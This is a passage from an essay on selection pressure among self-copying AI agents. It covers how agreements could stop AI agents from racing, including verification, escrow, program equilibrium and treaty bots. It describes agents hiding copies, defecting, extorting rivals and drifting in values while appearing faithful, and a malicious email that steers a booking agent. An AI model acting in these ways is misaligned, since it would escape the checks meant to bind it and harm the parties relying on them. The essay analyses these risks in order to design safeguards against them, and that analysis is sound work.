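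The ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer was a much larger agreement. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of the original CFCs has almost ended. The treaty removed much of the reward for staying out by restricting trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined. It also gave poorer countries more time, and a fund later helped them pay for the change. Chemical companies could sell substitutes instead.

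Someone eventually broke the ban. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although governments reported almost no production. In 2019 researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Scientists could detect the violation without the offenders' cooperation because the gas mixed into air that anyone could sample, but detection took about six years.

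A worldwide agreement among fast-copying agents would have trouble matching these conditions. Alanya had about a hundred fishers, and fairly few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. Entry was slow in both cases, since a newcomer needed a boat or a chemical plant. A population of agents could have millions of members and add many more overnight. Each might be able to hide a copy more easily than a fisher could hide a boat. Six years would be far too slow for catching a defector, because an agent whose copies doubled every month would have about 4,000 within a year if it could find the hardware.

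The agents might also have to give up more than the humans did. A refrigerator works without CFCs, and an Alanya fisher who left a good site could fish somewhere else that day and return to it later. An agent that wants expansion for its own sake has no substitute for it. Each human agreement covered a single activity and left its members free to compete in every other way. An agreement to suspend selection would have to cover anything that let some values spread faster than others.

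Copies of AI agents need chips and electricity, advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and large data centres are hard to hide. An agreement to limit computing power would therefore have fewer suppliers to watch than one that tried to count copies, and entry would be slower. These advantages would last at least until agents could make their own chips or do much more with the ones they had.

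## What one foresighted agent can do alone

An agent that foresees selection can, without its rivals' agreement, compete as hard as they do while the contest lasts and then spend its winnings on what it values. If the music lovers in the earlier example had spent all their income on copies, they would have doubled every round like their rivals and remained half the population.

The number of successors an agent leaves would then no longer depend on its values, so the covariance between the two in Price's equation would be zero. Foresight alone would suspend selection on values, without an agreement or anyone to enforce it.

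### Competing now and spending later

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect that goal. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes Omohundro's example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy the books it now wants to collect. The agent can foresee this, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change.

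Paul Christiano argues in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that evolution does not favour self-interest as such. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first agent would be foolish to start making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. It would instead gather resources as eagerly as the second, or join with others to stop the expansion, and make people happy later.

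Animals and human organisations don't behave like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals rarely work backwards from a distant goal, so evolution had to give them drives that lead to offspring even when they don't plan ahead. Humans can plan further ahead, but they can't make faithful copies of themselves. A charitable foundation that wants to grow has to hire people, and over time its values move towards those of the people it can hire. A family that planned to outbreed its neighbours for five centuries and then turn to music would depend on its distant descendants to remember the plan and still like music. Christiano expects neither obstacle to apply to machines that can plan over long periods and control their successors' values.

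This strategy would not fully suspend selection on values, because selection would still act on patience. Investors who can wait earn more and end up with more wealth, and people who care about how the next century is governed direct their political effort toward it. Christiano expects that the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who care now about what happens then. Concern for one's own near future would gradually disappear. An agent that wants music now, and would take no pleasure in it a thousand years later, can't use this strategy.

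Patience doesn't guarantee good values either, since a patient fanatic can use the strategy as well as a patient altruist can. Christiano was hopeful because people's wishes for the distant future seemed to him mostly altruistic. In *Should we expect the future to be good*, Neil Crawford reconstructs Christiano's argument, disputes all three of its premises, and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

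### When the waiting can end

An agent can put off its spending only if the race ends. If the music lovers copied the expanders for 100 rounds, they would still make up half the population. But if they then began to buy music while the expanders kept doubling, they would fall behind as they did in the original example. If the race never ended, they could avoid this only by never buying music.

In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Carl Shulman argued that the race for space ends. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to turn star systems into homes for happy people, while the "Locusts" only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. The Eudaimonians' probes also carry an instruction to start producing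 happy lives once there is nowhere left to colonise.

The extra instruction would barely slow a probe. A probe needs engines, fuel, shielding and a vast amount of technical knowledge anyway, and Shulman guessed that the instruction might add one part in a billion to the data and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall only a hundredth of a light year behind. Differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

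This small handicap has only a limited time to build up, because the universe is expanding and galaxies more than some billions of light years away are receding too fast for any probe to reach. Over an unlimited distance it would be fatal, since the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond. The limit on distance also reduces the incentive to waste resources on speed. Burning a whole solar system to reach the next one slightly sooner makes sense only while there are unclaimed systems ahead, so the Eudaimonians could stop doing this well before the end and keep the last systems intact.

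The economist Robin Hanson accepted the logic in a comment on the post but said that acting on it requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Another reader replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. Shulman's figures are guesses about machines that nobody has built. They also cover only carrying the instruction, not making sure that every later generation of probes still obeys it.

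### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano named the general idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Mathematicians use "strategy-stealing" for a proof that the second player has no strategy that always wins in certain games, such as noughts and crosses, where both players have the same aims and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had such a strategy, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible.

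In Christiano's version, an AI with bad values may find an excellent plan for shaping the distant future. An agent with good values can follow much the same plan to gain flexible influence, meaning money, computing power and political weight that it can later use for any purpose. Tomasik discusses a related argument from 2014 that an owner of a given percentage of the world's resources can keep that percentage as the world grows.

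Tomasik doubts that shares would be so stable. People invest in different things, so those who pick Google gain on those who pick Pets.com, an online shop that failed. Wars destroy some countries' capital and spare others', and revolutions have overthrown nearly every political order that once looked permanent. Christiano replied that his claim was only about averages, so an owner of 10% might end up with 3% or 20% but should expect about 10%. This is a good answer where the changes are due to luck, because random changes don't systematically favour any particular values and so aren't selection.

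Tomasik raised a point that is harder to answer, which is that if 10% of agents hold some value and the other 90% detest it, the majority may cooperate to stamp it out. Christiano conceded that this would disrupt his model. The minority can't copy the majority's strategy, because it only works for a majority. An agent with a small share can also be unable to copy a large rival simply because it can't afford something the rival has, such as a chip factory.

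### The cost of keeping successors faithful

Even where imitation works, a patient agent benefits only if its successors still have its values when the time comes to spend. People who disagree about whether competition will ever stop shaping values disagree mainly about whether an agent's successors would keep its values that long.

One side observes that some values help their holders compete. Agents that enjoy hard work, for example, may do better than agents that enjoy leisure. The other side replies that a sufficiently foresighted lover of leisure would notice this, work as hard as anyone and rest later. But that reply assumes that making sure its successors share its values takes the agent no time or resources. An agent that wants a particular future has to check its successors' values, while one that is content for any successor to become powerful can use that time to grow.

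An agent that only copied itself exactly would keep its values but gain no new abilities, while its rivals redesigned themselves and pulled ahead. To keep up, it has to build successors that differ from it and are often more capable, and then decide whether it can trust them. Tomasik quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, about an AI that makes a billion changes to itself without proving each one safe. Yudkowsky considers failure practically certain if each change has a small, independent chance of corrupting the AI's goals.

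If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the AI's goals, the AI has essentially no chance of keeping them through a billion changes. If the risk is one in a billion, its chance is about 37%, and if the risk is one in a trillion, its chance is 99.9%. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI prove that each change preserves its goals. Tomasik doubts that it could, because the most promising AI systems learn in ways that are hard to interpret, and because a less intelligent system would have to verify a more intelligent one. He adds that competing AIs may sacrifice reliability to improve themselves quickly.

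Redesign is not the only area where protecting its values can put an agent at a disadvantage. An agent that fears new experiences might change its values will explore less, as some religious people avoid ideas that might weaken their faith. An agent that is unsure whether its copies will keep its values will send out fewer of them. Countries faced a similar risk when they founded colonies, which often broke away later. Yet some of those colonies became very powerful and spread much of the parent country's language and law. An agent that cared only about having influential descendants of some kind could count this as a success.

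Selection also favours some stability, because agents whose successors resemble them have more descendants like themselves. A lineage with too little stability soon loses the traits that made it succeed, but others overtake a lineage that spends too long on checks. Selection would then favour an intermediate level of stability, lower than an agent could achieve. That level might be lowest at a frontier, such as an empty star system or a new kind of computer, where there is a lot to gain from speed and new designs are hardest to check. If this is right, values would keep changing, which would give selection new variation to act on.

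The careless agent doesn't really win such a contest, because its own values may be gone after a few redesigns, along with those of the careful agents it outgrew. The contest spreads a willingness to let values change, together with whichever of the changed values grow fastest.

#### An example with invented figures

Two agents start with equal resources. One grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the other because it checks its successors. After t years its share of their combined resources is about

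share = 1 / (1 + e^(0.001t))

The slower agent holds 47.5% of the two agents' combined resources after 100 years, 27% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000. Its share depends on the gap between the two growth rates and how long that gap lasts, so the faster agent's own rate hardly matters. An agent that lost 1% of its resources once, and then grew as fast as its rival, would instead hold 49.7% permanently.

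A fast-growing agent may run out of resources long before 5,000 years have passed. It would have to double only about 82 times to grow from one kilogram of hardware to the mass of the Earth. If checking made each doubling take 1% longer, the careful agent would be less than one doubling behind when its rival reached that mass, and would hold about 36% of their combined total. That is a large loss, but the agent could still do a great deal with what remained. Checking would not suspend selection, but the delay might not be ruinous, provided that growth ended soon enough and the careful agent could then keep its share.

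#### Could the checks become almost free?

Shulman expected computers to keep values stable by storing several copies of a file, comparing them and correcting any that differ. This solves the problem of copying errors, but a successor with exactly the code its designer intended may still behave in ways the designer didn't foresee.

An AI could also keep its goals in a separate part of its program, so that it could rebuild its planning and its knowledge of the world as often as it liked without changing them. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks it may be possible to build competitive AIs like this, with their values in small modules that they store in many copies and protect from changes elsewhere. He expects much less drift within each such AI, but he still expects the values of AIs as a whole to shift, because competition would let some AIs gain influence over others.

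Tomasik is more doubtful that goals will be separable. Future AI may consist of many interacting parts with no overall goal written down anywhere, like a human brain or an economy. Even a goal that an AI stores separately can change in effect when the rest of the system changes. An instruction to protect "people" depends on what the system counts as a person, and a successor with a more detailed understanding of the world may count different things as people. Digital minds are also easier to edit than brains, which could speed up drift in any agent that doesn't guard against it.

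A third reply is that human biology caused most of the instability seen so far. People die and can't read one another's minds, while AI agents might have neither limit. However, human societies already differ in how hard they try to preserve their values, and the most powerful ones today are not the ones that try hardest. This is weak evidence about AI, because strict societies enforce conformity with censorship and police, which also hinder trade and science. An agent that could inspect its successors' code might not need censorship or police.

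How much an agent loses by staying faithful to its goals therefore depends on how many resources a system needs to verify the goals of a more capable one, which is still an open technical question. If verification needs almost none, a patient agent could keep nearly all of its competitive position. If it continues to need many, the agent would foresee exactly what it was losing each year but be unable to stop the loss.

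### Where imitation fails

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, lists seven reasons why agents with good values might be unable to match their rivals. Apart from races that every party dislikes, these are cases in which one side has an advantage and is glad to use it. Patience helps agents with good values in some of these cases.

Foresight helps most against incautious rivals. An agent that stops to work out what is good may lose ground to one that simply acts, but it can put off much of that thinking. For example, a civilisation could launch the probes Shulman describes with an order to obey later messages, then decide what they should build. An agent can't postpone thinking about actions it could never undo, however, and a reckless rival can win by taking one. Christiano granted that a competitor unable to reason about the future might still win if it killed everyone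 else.

Some agents care about things that are easy to hurt. If an agent wants to protect living humans, it has to keep them fed and safe throughout the contest, while its rival has nobody to look after. An agent that only wanted there to be happy humans eventually could create them later, but it can't postpone caring for people who are already alive. As the agent grew, feeding them would take a shrinking share of its income, but a rival could still threaten them to extract concessions.

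The winning strategy might require tyranny or vast numbers of suffering workers. A patient agent that weighs harms against benefits could accept this for the sake of the good it would do later, and so keep up with its competitors. It might still lose a great deal by its own values, because the suffering would be real and the later good might never come. Carlsmith notes that free societies have done well for only about a century, which is little evidence about what works best among all possible political systems.

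Patience doesn't help an agent whose values include moral constraints. An agent that refuses to lie can't match a liar by lying now and telling the truth later, because its rule forbids lying at any time. It can look for honest ways to get the same result, and sometimes a reputation for honesty will make up for the disadvantage. Otherwise, the agent has to accept the disadvantage or give up the value it was trying to preserve.

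Waiting also doesn't help if some values are easier to spread by persuasion. An agent can copy a rival's methods of persuasion, but its own message may still appeal to fewer listeners. If persuasion can change the agent itself, it may have to stop listening, and then it will miss useful information.

Rivals that don't care about value drift are more dangerous to a patient agent, because it has saved everything for its distant successors. If those successors change their values, the patient agent loses everything, while an agent that enjoyed its resources as it went would lose only its future.

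The most serious case is the growth-maximising agent, which wants expansion for its own sake. Carlsmith gives the example of burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. An AI that wanted to make paperclips would hate to burn a galaxy it could turn into paperclips, so it would gladly agree with its rivals to stop. A growth-maximising agent would not want to stop, because it has no other use for the galaxy.

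A patient agent can match such a rival's speed only by burning resources it had hoped to save. Suppose that both burn nine-tenths of every star system they reach, so each ends up with half the systems. The patient agent then has only 5% of the original resources left to use for its values, while its rival has lost nothing it cared about. If the patient agent burns less, it may fall behind and lose the systems altogether. Its prospects are much better if burning resources adds little speed, as Shulman expected near the end of colonisation, and if the agent can defend what it holds with few resources.

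Carlsmith admits that he chose the hardest rival to match, and that competition might never produce it. Hanson's *On Evolved Values* gives a reason to expect something like it, since agents that don't try to win the evolutionary contest dwindle, as the music lovers did. A patient agent's values may also change if it does try to win. Christiano observed that organisations which value growth for its own sake tend to expand aggressively, while others find it hard to grow as a means to something else without compromising their values. If an agent's successor came to value expansion for its own sake, it would behave just as its makers intended while the race went on. They could not tell from its behaviour that anything had changed until it kept expanding when it was time to stop.

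## Agreements among AI agents: what they can fix and how they could be made binding

A patient agent can keep up with its rivals, but it can end the race only if they agree to end it too. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about agreement when all the agents dislike the race, because every party would gain. He is much less hopeful about growth-maximising agents, which want the race to continue. An agreement with such an agent could at most divide territory, and would last only as long as somebody could force the agent to stay within its share.

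### Races that every party dislikes

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modeled an unrestrained race to colonize the stars. Ships called "seeds" land at stars or other "oases", grow a colony there and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights, so each oasis belongs to whoever arrives first. Eventually, the colonists at the front are the descendants of those who spread fastest, and everyone who stopped to do something else is far behind. A colony at the very front launches just enough seeds for one to survive the journey, so if 999 in every 1,000 die on the way, it launches 1,000.

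Colonists who wanted the stars for anything other than the race itself would do better to divide them in advance and travel slowly. Hanson's model rules this out, because he could not see how anyone would enforce a claim to an empty star against ships moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonists who dislike the race don't stop it in the model, since selection eventually leaves the front to those who behave as if they wanted it, so an agreement would have to come early. Hanson (2008) later wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". *Space races* questions how much selection there would be, because ships that crossed very long distances in one trip would go through few generations.

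Arms races are a more familiar case. Suppose two agents each have 100 units of computing power and use 40 of them to guard against the other. If both cut this to 10, neither becomes weaker relative to the other, and each has 30 more units for what it values. But an agent that makes the cut alone may lose everything.

### When repeated dealings are enough

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, give the traditional payoffs, with the agent's own payoff first in each pair:

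| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets more by racing, whether the rival holds back (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The same is true for the rival, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if both had held back.

If the two meet again and again, each can punish the other for cheating. Suppose both hold back until one of them races, and after that both race forever. Let δ be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if the agent is impatient, or if the game may end before the next round. The agent then compares two totals:

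holding back: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ 1/2

An agent has no reason to cheat if δ, the weight it gives the next round relative to this one, is at least 1/2. AI agents that care about the distant future and don't age should easily meet this threshold. However, the threshold depends on the payoffs and on how soon the other side notices cheating. If the payoff from cheating once were 101 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.98. If the payoff were 5 but the other side took ten rounds to notice, the condition would become δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, so δ would have to be at least about 0.93.

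Patience doesn't help if cheating is likely enough to win for good. Suppose cheating has a probability p of putting the agent permanently ahead, so that it gets 5 in every later round, and otherwise leads to endless racing at 1 a round. For an almost perfectly patient agent, cheating is worth about 5p + (1 − p) a round on average, which is more than the 3 from keeping the agreement whenever p is above one half. A race for control of the future may well be like this, because the winner would never have to face the loser again.

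Even where the condition holds, cooperation is possible but not certain. Two agents that each expect the other to race will both race, and neither can do better by changing course alone. They need a way to move to the better outcome together and to trust each other to do so.

### Fearon's two obstacles

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that rational states ever fight. Assadi relies on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that private information and the inability to make binding promises prevent states from agreeing on a peaceful division.

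Suppose two agents dispute 100 units of resources, and fighting would cost each of them 10. If both believe that the first has a 60% chance of winning, the first expects 50 from a fight and the second expects 30. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both as fighting. But if each privately believes that it has a 65% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a fight, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

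They could settle this by showing each other their forces, but each would like to appear stronger than it is, and revealing its real forces may make them more vulnerable. In Assadi's example, if the United States proved that it could strike back after a nuclear attack, it might help an enemy destroy that ability. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof may solve this problem, because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a commercial version, in which an agent certifies that it has enough money without disclosing its balance.

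AI agents could also serve as inspectors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that an AI system would be more trustworthy if it could commit itself to erasing any private information it received. Two rivals might let such a system examine their arsenals, report only each side's chance of winning, and then delete what it had seen. They would still have to trust the inspector, and each would have to show it everything, since a hidden weapon would make the estimate wrong.

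Resolve is even harder to demonstrate than strength. A human leader who would really fight over an island can't easily prove it, because a bluffer would say the same things. Assadi mentions two possible remedies, reliable lie detectors and artificial decision-makers whose intentions others can read.

Suppose the two sides agree on the odds and the first takes 60% of the territory. It is now stronger and can use its gains to demand more. The second side can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. The problem would be severe for fast-growing agents. If one agent could double its forces in a month, its promise not to use them would be worth little unless something made the promise binding.

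Escrow is one way to make an agreement binding. Each party leaves a deposit with a third party and loses it if caught cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cheating a cooperative rival gains 2, so a deposit removes the temptation if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 2. Holding back is then the better choice even if the rival races. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the deposit has to be above 20. According to Assadi, Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed deposits of this kind for environmental treaties. In an agreement about the long-run future, though, the gain from cheating could be larger than anything an agent is able to deposit.

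*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow alongside assurance contracts, which bind those who sign only if enough others sign too. An assurance contract would suit a restraint agreement, since no agent would have to give up an advantage before its rivals did. But someone still has to hold any deposits in escrow and decide who has cheated. Businesses leave that to the courts, but sovereign states have no court that can compel them. AI agents might not need a court if their promises were part of the programs that run them.

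### Programs that read each other's code

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a way to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Moshe Tennenholtz, a computer scientist, later developed the idea under the name "program equilibrium". It works as follows:

1. Each party writes a program that will choose on its behalf.
2. The parties exchange programs, and each program receives the other's source code as its input.
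3. Both programs run, and their outputs decide what happens.

The two programs are in equilibrium if neither party could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's code with its own. It holds back if the two match exactly and races otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. If both parties submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one party submits a different program, the other's CliqueBot races, and the party that switched gets at most 1. Neither therefore has a reason to switch, even though they will never meet again and nobody can punish them afterwards.

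*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that copies of CliqueBot fail to cooperate if one contains even a tiny, irrelevant difference, such as an extra comment. Barasz and colleagues warn that a world of such programs would resemble all-out war between incompatible cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones belonged on it.

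If each program simulates the other to see what it does, neither ever finishes, because each is simulating a program that is simulating it.

Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects if it doesn't. As long as the logic it uses is sound, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so nobody can exploit it.

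It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each waits for proof about the other, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation. In fact they cooperate, for the following reason:

1. Suppose there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates, and so it will cooperate.
2. Anyone who reads the two programs can therefore prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
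3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, covers exactly this kind of statement. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S itself.
4. So there is a proof that both cooperate. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

The theorem's condition is hard to meet, though the theorem can seem to produce a proof from nothing. For most statements S, a system of arithmetic can't prove that if S is provable, then S is true. It can here because a proof that both FairBots cooperate would lead each of them to cooperate. They settle on cooperation rather than defection because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates and defects only if it finds none.

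FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different system of logic. A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but Barasz and colleagues note that the result still holds if the program checks every proof up to a large enough length.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with anyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program defects against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it defects against unconditional cooperators. An agent that restrained itself regardless of what others did would get a payoff of 0 against PrudentBot, so an agreement to hold back has to be conditional to survive among agents of this kind.

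The theory has practical limits. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. FairBot defects whenever it fails to find a proof that the other program will cooperate, so two programs that would cooperate if they could verify each other may race instead. Lin and colleagues propose using language models to interpret the other side's code. In 84% to 88% of cases, the best model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested could tell from code alone whether a simple strategy would keep cooperating. But a judgement that is usually right protects an agent less than a proof does, especially when a rival can search for a program that the model will misread.

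Programs of this kind can also make an unfair deal as stable as an equal one, because each party only has to do better than it could guarantee itself alone. An agent might submit a program that races unless its rival hands over most of the gains. If the rival believes the threat, giving in may be its better choice. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make commitments "dual-use", because it also enables extortion and brinkmanship and may leave nobody able to back down. If two agents made such threats at once, both could end up in the race they were trying to avoid.

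### Machines that enforce the terms

Rivals could build a machine together and give it the power to enforce their agreement, instead of reading each other's code. Assadi discusses a proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", robots that would enforce an agreement without taking orders from any of their makers. Each party would have to make sure the others had not hidden a flaw in the design.

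It can be hard to tell what a program will do even when everyone can read its code. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest write programs that look harmless to expert reviewers but secretly misbehave. In 2015 the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a scenario in which two countries had agreed to inspect each other's warheads during disarmament. The detector compared each object with a trusted reference and answered only "yes" or "no", to avoid revealing the weapon's design. The winning program changed how many bytes of data the detector analysed, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead, and a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

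One contest doesn't show that hidden flaws always get through. Assadi reports a suggestion that the winning trick might have failed in a language designed for formal verification, where a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The parties could still misunderstand the specification.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) presents a design that enforces an agreement without looking inside the agent. The parties write a formal contract, and the agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which is its only channel to the outside world. Before the agent can take an action, such as making a payment, it must supply a proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a fairly small program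 can do the checking.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, can book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agent's 300-euro fee in escrow. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays its agency a commission, but the booking fails because the agent can't prove that the hotel has the required rating. Later, a malicious email persuades the agent to try to send the passport to a stranger, which also fails. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's motive or the email's deception to stop either action. Once the trip is booked and the visa granted, the agent proves that it has finished and receives the fee without needing the family's approval.

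Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold for any agent, even a hostile one. The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's open software and the formal descriptions of what each tool does in the world. They can check before signing that the right software is running. The problem seen in the Underhanded C Contest remains, but it is confined to the parts they have to trust. For example, a proof about a detector's readings is useless if the description of the detector is wrong.

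A restraint agreement would also be much harder to write than a travel contract. The parties couldn't just forbid any action that "lets some values spread faster than others", because no one knows how to state that precisely. They would have to limit something measurable, such as computing power, and accept that some selection might still occur. Ciliberto and colleagues developed their system for one agent under one contract, whereas a restraint agreement might cover millions of agents. Above all, the Airlock controls only what passes through it, so the contract would not bind a copy of the agent on a computer elsewhere.

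### Merging goals

Agents might avoid the need for enforcement by becoming one agent. Two agents, A and B, could build a joint successor, hand over all their resources and have it maximise a weighted sum of their goals:

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Here U_A and U_B measure how well the outcome satisfies each agent, and w is a number between 0 and 1. Millidge mentions work by the AI researcher Andrew Critch on combining goals in this way and compares the weights to shares in a company. If A and B agree about the facts, no alternative to the successor's best plan would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Their values also stop competing, because the successor has both.

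The parties first have to settle on w, and the stronger one will want a larger share. That brings back the problem of private information, since each gains by exaggerating its strength. They also need a common scale, because otherwise A could multiply all its numbers by ten and dominate the sum without giving up anything.

A weighted sum can also produce a division that one side would refuse to sign. Suppose A and B value every star system equally, however many they already have, and A's weight, w, is 0.6. The successor gains 0.6 from each system it uses for A and 0.4 from each one it uses for B, so it gives every system to A. The division is more even if each agent values extra systems less the more it has. With logarithmic values, for example, the same weights give A 60% of the systems and B 40%. Otherwise, A and B could write the division into the agreement or draw lots.

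Differences in belief cause another difficulty. Suppose A is confident that a new source of energy will work and B is confident that it won't. A would accept less weight for its values in the merged successor if the source fails, in return for more if it succeeds, and B would take the other side of that bet. Both therefore prefer a successor that gives more weight to the values of whichever agent turns out to be right. If they make many such bets, the agent with worse predictions may find that its values have almost no influence on the successor, even though it joined the merger to protect them.

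Merging also requires each agent to state its goals in a form the successor can use, and a trained system may not contain such a statement. Each agent would then have to stop existing separately, because one that kept a secret backup could contribute to the merger, share in its gains and still compete from outside.

### Whether AI agents could see into one another

Millidge expects AI agents to cooperate much better than humans do. They could send one another their internal states directly instead of compressing their thoughts into language, as people must. They could remember a betrayal from 60 years ago that a human community would have forgotten, so a bad reputation would harm them more. They could also read one another's internal workings to catch cheats, and could even combine their weights or goals so that they are no longer separate parties.

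He adds that empires have stayed limited in size partly because rulers depend on people with other aims. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer a province had to worry that the general might want to be pharaoh. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

These advantages are possible, but each depends on the agents being able to trust what they receive. A direct channel between minds could carry an attack as easily as an honest thought. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* treats it as an open question how agents could make sure that messages contain no jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its rules) or hidden communications. Reputation also requires a lasting identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that without one, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and a copyable agent could do this with very little effort.

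Millidge says cooperation depends on roughly equal power. An agent stronger than any single rival still needs partners, because the others can unite against it, unless it is stronger than all of them combined. He also considers AIs that could work out the ideal moment to break an agreement, although he allows that the moment might never come.

Assadi doubts that future agents will be so transparent to one another. Some writers on AI expect advanced systems to prove their good faith by sharing their code and modifying themselves so that they can't break their agreements. But if future systems resemble today's trained networks, Assadi argues, they may have little more understanding or control of their own workings than humans have of their brains. Such an agent could let a rival inspect it completely and still leave both of them unsure what it would do. Lin and colleagues likewise describe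 the policies of present systems as incomprehensible to other agents.

Assadi allows that agents might redesign themselves to be easier to read if this helped them cooperate. Lin and colleagues propose something similar on a small scale, with agents that act through short, readable programs instead of directly through a network. In cooperative test games, these agents could adapt to one another's programs. However, the program would have to control what the agent does. If the network that wrote it could still act by another route, a rival could not rely on the program to predict the agent's behavior.

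Engineers have recently designed several tools that agents could use to check one another, but most check something narrower than what an agent wants. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) covers how an agent can prove whom it represents, so that an insurer's agent knows it is dealing with the hospital's. *aCAPTCHA* (2026) lets two agents that have never met set each other a timed challenge. Passing shows that the other party is a capable AI agent, but it may still intend to cheat. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) discusses ways to confirm that an agent did a computation correctly without repeating all of it. One method that is practical for large language models needs at least one honest party to challenge false results.

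*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent is running the model it claims to run. A checker feeds the model an input from the agent's records and compares the new output with the original. The input's sender signed it, so the agent can't invent a convenient one. Different models produced the same characters only about 6% of the time, so a few checks should expose a substitute.

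This test resembles a working version of CliqueBot, because agents could recognise others that run the same model without understanding how it works. It should also work despite trivial differences in wording that would make an exact comparison of code fail. But agents built on the same model may already have similar values and so need an agreement less. When agents run different models, confirming which model a rival runs is useful only if somebody knows how that model behaves when it has a real chance to win by cheating.

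These tools also work only on an agent that has presented itself for inspection. A restraint agreement depends just as much on no other copies existing, which an agent can't prove by showing one copy. The parties would need a nearly complete list of the hardware that could run a copy. They might get one while a few factories make all the advanced chips, but a single data centre missing from the list could hold an agent that never joined the agreement.

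## How defectors, newcomers and drift could restore selection

Selection could return even if AI agents have signed a restraint agreement and can verify one another well enough to rely on it. A member could defect, or a newcomer could appear. The members could also keep to the terms while their values drifted, until they no longer wanted the agreement.

Defectors, newcomers and drift each need a different defence. A defector has made a promise, so the other members can require a deposit from it and watch for cheating. A newcomer has promised nothing and may have nothing to lose. A member whose values have drifted may be sincere, in which case an inspector would find no plan to cheat.

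### Defectors

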